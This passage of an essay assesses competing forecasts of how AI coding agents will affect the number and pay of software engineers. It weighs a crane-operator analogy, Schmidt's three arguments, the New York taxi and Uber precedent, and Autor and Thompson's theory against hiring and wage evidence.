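Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest on the number of engineers. They compare the future engineer with a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. Every crane needs an operator, but a building site with a crane needs far fewer people to carry bricks. The need for someone to be accountable guarantees work for some engineers, but not necessarily for as many as today. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that demand for software, unlike demand for food, is nowhere near its limit. Their forecast therefore depends on the elasticity of demand, and estimates from Bessen's figures run from about 0.55 to 1.9. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that many individual careers may be rocky even if total demand stays healthy, and plan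 to write about that separately.

Schmidt gives three reasons for his forecast: most companies are short of good ideas rather than developers, AI raises output faster than demand can grow, and restaurant owners, coaches and teachers will make their own software. Rachitsky's figures on openings fit the first reason. Since the start of 2023, openings for product managers, who decide what to build, have grown by 56 percent and those for engineers by 43 percent. Schmidt's only evidence for the second is a freelancer he knows who runs six projects at once. If that were typical, clients would have to want six times as many projects to keep every freelancer busy. The third reason is weaker than it looks, because a restaurant owner who never hired a developer takes no job away by making a tool. Whoever sold the subscription that the tool replaces loses the business. So far the number of developers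 has grown, though more slowly than before, and Schmidt could fairly reply that good agents have been available for only about a year.

The taxi comparison is the only one of the four with a completed example. LSRX reports that New Yorkers took about 190 million taxi and app rides a year around 2013 and about 290 million in 2019. Over the same years, the price of a medallion, the licence to run a yellow cab, fell by more than 80 percent. Research cited in the essay found that, across American cities, Uber's arrival cut taxi drivers' earnings by about 10 percent relative to other workers, and the number of self-employed drivers grew by nearly half. App drivers in New York earned a median of $14.25 an hour after expenses in October 2017. The app made it easy to enter the trade, and new drivers took most of the gain from the extra rides.

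Much of the loss in New York came from the end of a legal cap on the number of cabs, and software never had such a cap. Experienced developers also have some protection that taxi drivers lacked, because passengers can judge a driver within minutes, while a client may take a year to learn that a program is badly made. The evidence so far doesn't fit the taxi comparison either. Employers have stopped hiring beginners, and developers' pay has kept up with the typical worker's. The comparison is more likely to hold among freelancers and makers of new apps, where newcomers may be entering the field outside payrolls.

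Autor and Thompson's theory fits young developers best. If AI does the simple tasks that companies used to give beginners, companies should employ fewer beginners and pay them more. Both have happened, although the pay gain was small and has been shrinking. The theory is harder to test for experienced developers, whose numbers have grown while their base pay has barely changed. AI may now do some of their expert tasks, opening the work to more people. Or demand may have grown, and salaries, which most employers revise once a year, have yet to catch up. Starting pay adjusts faster than the pay of existing staff, and for older hires in exposed jobs it has risen slightly faster than elsewhere. This is weak evidence that experience is becoming more valuable.
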